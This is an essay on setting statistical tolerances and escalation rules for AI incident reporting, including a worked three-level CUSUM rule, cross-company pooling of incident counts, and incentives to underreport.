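The first step is to agree on categories, because developers currently measure different things. OpenAI estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of a mental health crisis. Anthropic looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations and found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000. Even one company's figures are easy to confuse. Gomez and colleagues describe OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users as covering psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI reported signs of suicidal planning separately.

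The second step is to measure continuously. Both companies' figures come from one-off studies. Anthropic's study did find that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but there was no rule for deciding whether that rise required a response.

The last step is to set the tolerances. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.07%, or 560,000, show signs of psychosis or mania. The developer could agree to report any of these:

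- a spike, such as one week above 0.10%
- a sustained rise, such as four weeks in a row above 0.08%
- a total above 700,000 people a week, whatever the percentage

The third limit covers growth in use. If the service reached a billion users and the percentage didn't change, the total would reach 700,000.

In a random sample of a million users, a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% is easy to detect, because it means about 800 cases instead of 700, nearly four standard deviations above normal. Deciding how much harm to tolerate is harder and can't be done with statistics alone.

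### An example rule with three levels

For separate incidents, a team could combine rate, severity and exposure as follows. The rule is for the system in the example log, which has 1,000 sessions a day and normally one incident per 15,000 sessions. The CUSUM score uses intervals measured in sessions, and reaching any one of the limits in a table row triggers that row's response.

| Level | CUSUM score | Severity | Total at each 30-day review | Response |
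|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 2 | A near miss that could have been serious | 6 in the past 30 days | An analyst checks for duplicates, shared causes and changes in logging or traffic |
| Investigation | 4 | One serious incident | 10 in the past 60 days | A named manager investigates and can pause new releases |
| Restriction | 6 | Two serious incidents within 30 days | 20 in the past 60 days | The developer limits the feature or withdraws the release until it has fixed the cause |

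Events such as help with a biological weapon go straight to restriction.

In the example log, the rule starts a watch on day 112, when the score passes 2. If incidents continued every five days after day 116, the score would reach 4 on day 131 and 6 on day 156. That is slow, so two additions are worthwhile. If nobody explains the rise with evidence within ten days, the watch becomes an investigation, which here would begin on day 122. The investigating manager can also impose a restriction at any time, so the score of 6 is a backstop in case nobody decides.

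The strictest limits need to be the least likely to give false alarms, because a restriction is a far greater burden than an analyst's check. At the normal rate, the score would reach 6 by chance only about once in 80 years. If one incident in 20 is serious, two serious ones would fall within 30 days by chance about once in nine years.

Now suppose traffic had tripled after day 88. The score per session stays at zero, but at the review on day 120, six incidents in 30 days trigger a watch. The analyst sees that traffic explains the increase, so there is no reason to withdraw the release. If incidents continue at the same pace, twelve in 60 days trigger an investigation at the review on day 150. The manager then has to decide whether the service should keep growing before it becomes safer per session.

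The rule also needs a condition for ending a watch. A team could end the watch once the score is back at zero and the total is below its limit. Without such a condition, managers may be reluctant to start a watch.

### Too few incidents for a baseline

Gomez and colleagues concede that most AI records contain too few incidents for a useful baseline. A new system with four incidents in its first year could have a true rate of about one to ten a year, so even an apparent tripling might not reflect a real change.

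Lack of history is a good reason not to rely on the score alone in the first year or two. It matters less for the limits on totals and severity, which a team can set without any history by deciding how much harm it is willing to accept. More frequent signals, such as near misses or flagged answers, can provide a baseline sooner, as long as the team checks that they rise and fall with real harm. A provisional baseline should have a review date, or it may become permanent by default.

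### Patterns across companies

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Suppose ten companies each average one incident of a certain kind a month, and a new jailbreak doubles the rate for all of them. A typical company then sees two incidents in a month, but at the old rate it would see two or more by chance in about a quarter of months. Together the companies see 20, and at the old rate they would see at least 20 by chance about once in 290 months.

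Somebody therefore has to combine the counts from different companies. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that detecting "frequency acceleration" across companies requires shared definitions, compatible records and agreements to exchange data. A monthly count by category and a measure of use would be enough for a first alarm, without revealing anyone's conversations. The body that collects the counts should also test each company separately, because the combined total can hide a rise at a single company.

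Developers would miss some patterns even if they cooperated fully. Gomez and Machado report that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

### Penalties and honest reporting

A rule based on counts gives people a reason to keep the count low. Suppose staff report 60% of incidents, and managers then start cutting the bonuses of teams with many reports. If the reporting share falls to 20%, the failure rate could triple without changing the number of reported incidents. Outside regulation has the same problem. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers see most early warning signs and have the least institutional incentive to report them.

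The usual remedy is to penalise concealment and inaction rather than a high incident count. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's reporting duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission doesn't treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. That helps, but a report could still lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit.

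People who report near misses probably need more protection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems run by regulators with those run by other government agencies. US aviation has one of the second kind, in which pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes identifying details before it shares a report. A similar system for AI could collect near misses, while reporting serious harm would remain mandatory.

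None of this fully removes the incentive to underreport failures, because a restriction still hurts the developer. So I would not let a restriction depend only on reports the developer controls. An outside auditor could grade a random sample of answers and compare the sample's failure rate with the reported one. A sudden fall in reports should also prompt a check, especially just after a new penalty takes effect.

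### Whether a tolerated level excuses harm

The Grok case shows why people might object to tolerances on principle. A regulator that announced an acceptable number of sexualised images of children per hour would rightly cause outrage. The EU has banned AI systems that generate such material, or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

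For harms like these, the tolerated level should be zero, meaning that every known case requires a response. A developer still has to measure the rate to know whether its safeguards work. Under the ban, the provider of a system that isn't intended to produce such images can comply by having adequate safeguards, which the law describes as those that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Someone has to decide what reduction is sufficient, and they can decide better with a measured rate.

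For most other harms, refusing to set a level means tolerating whatever level occurs, without anyone having to defend it. If a level is published, victims and regulators can at least argue that it is too high.

The objection is stronger when developers set the limit themselves, because a company could choose one just above its current rate and then have no reason to improve. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed definitions and measurements, developers will in effect set their own baselines, which will differ between companies without anyone examining why. A regulator could instead set the limit after hearing from the people affected, and lower it every year unless the developer shows that it can't do better.
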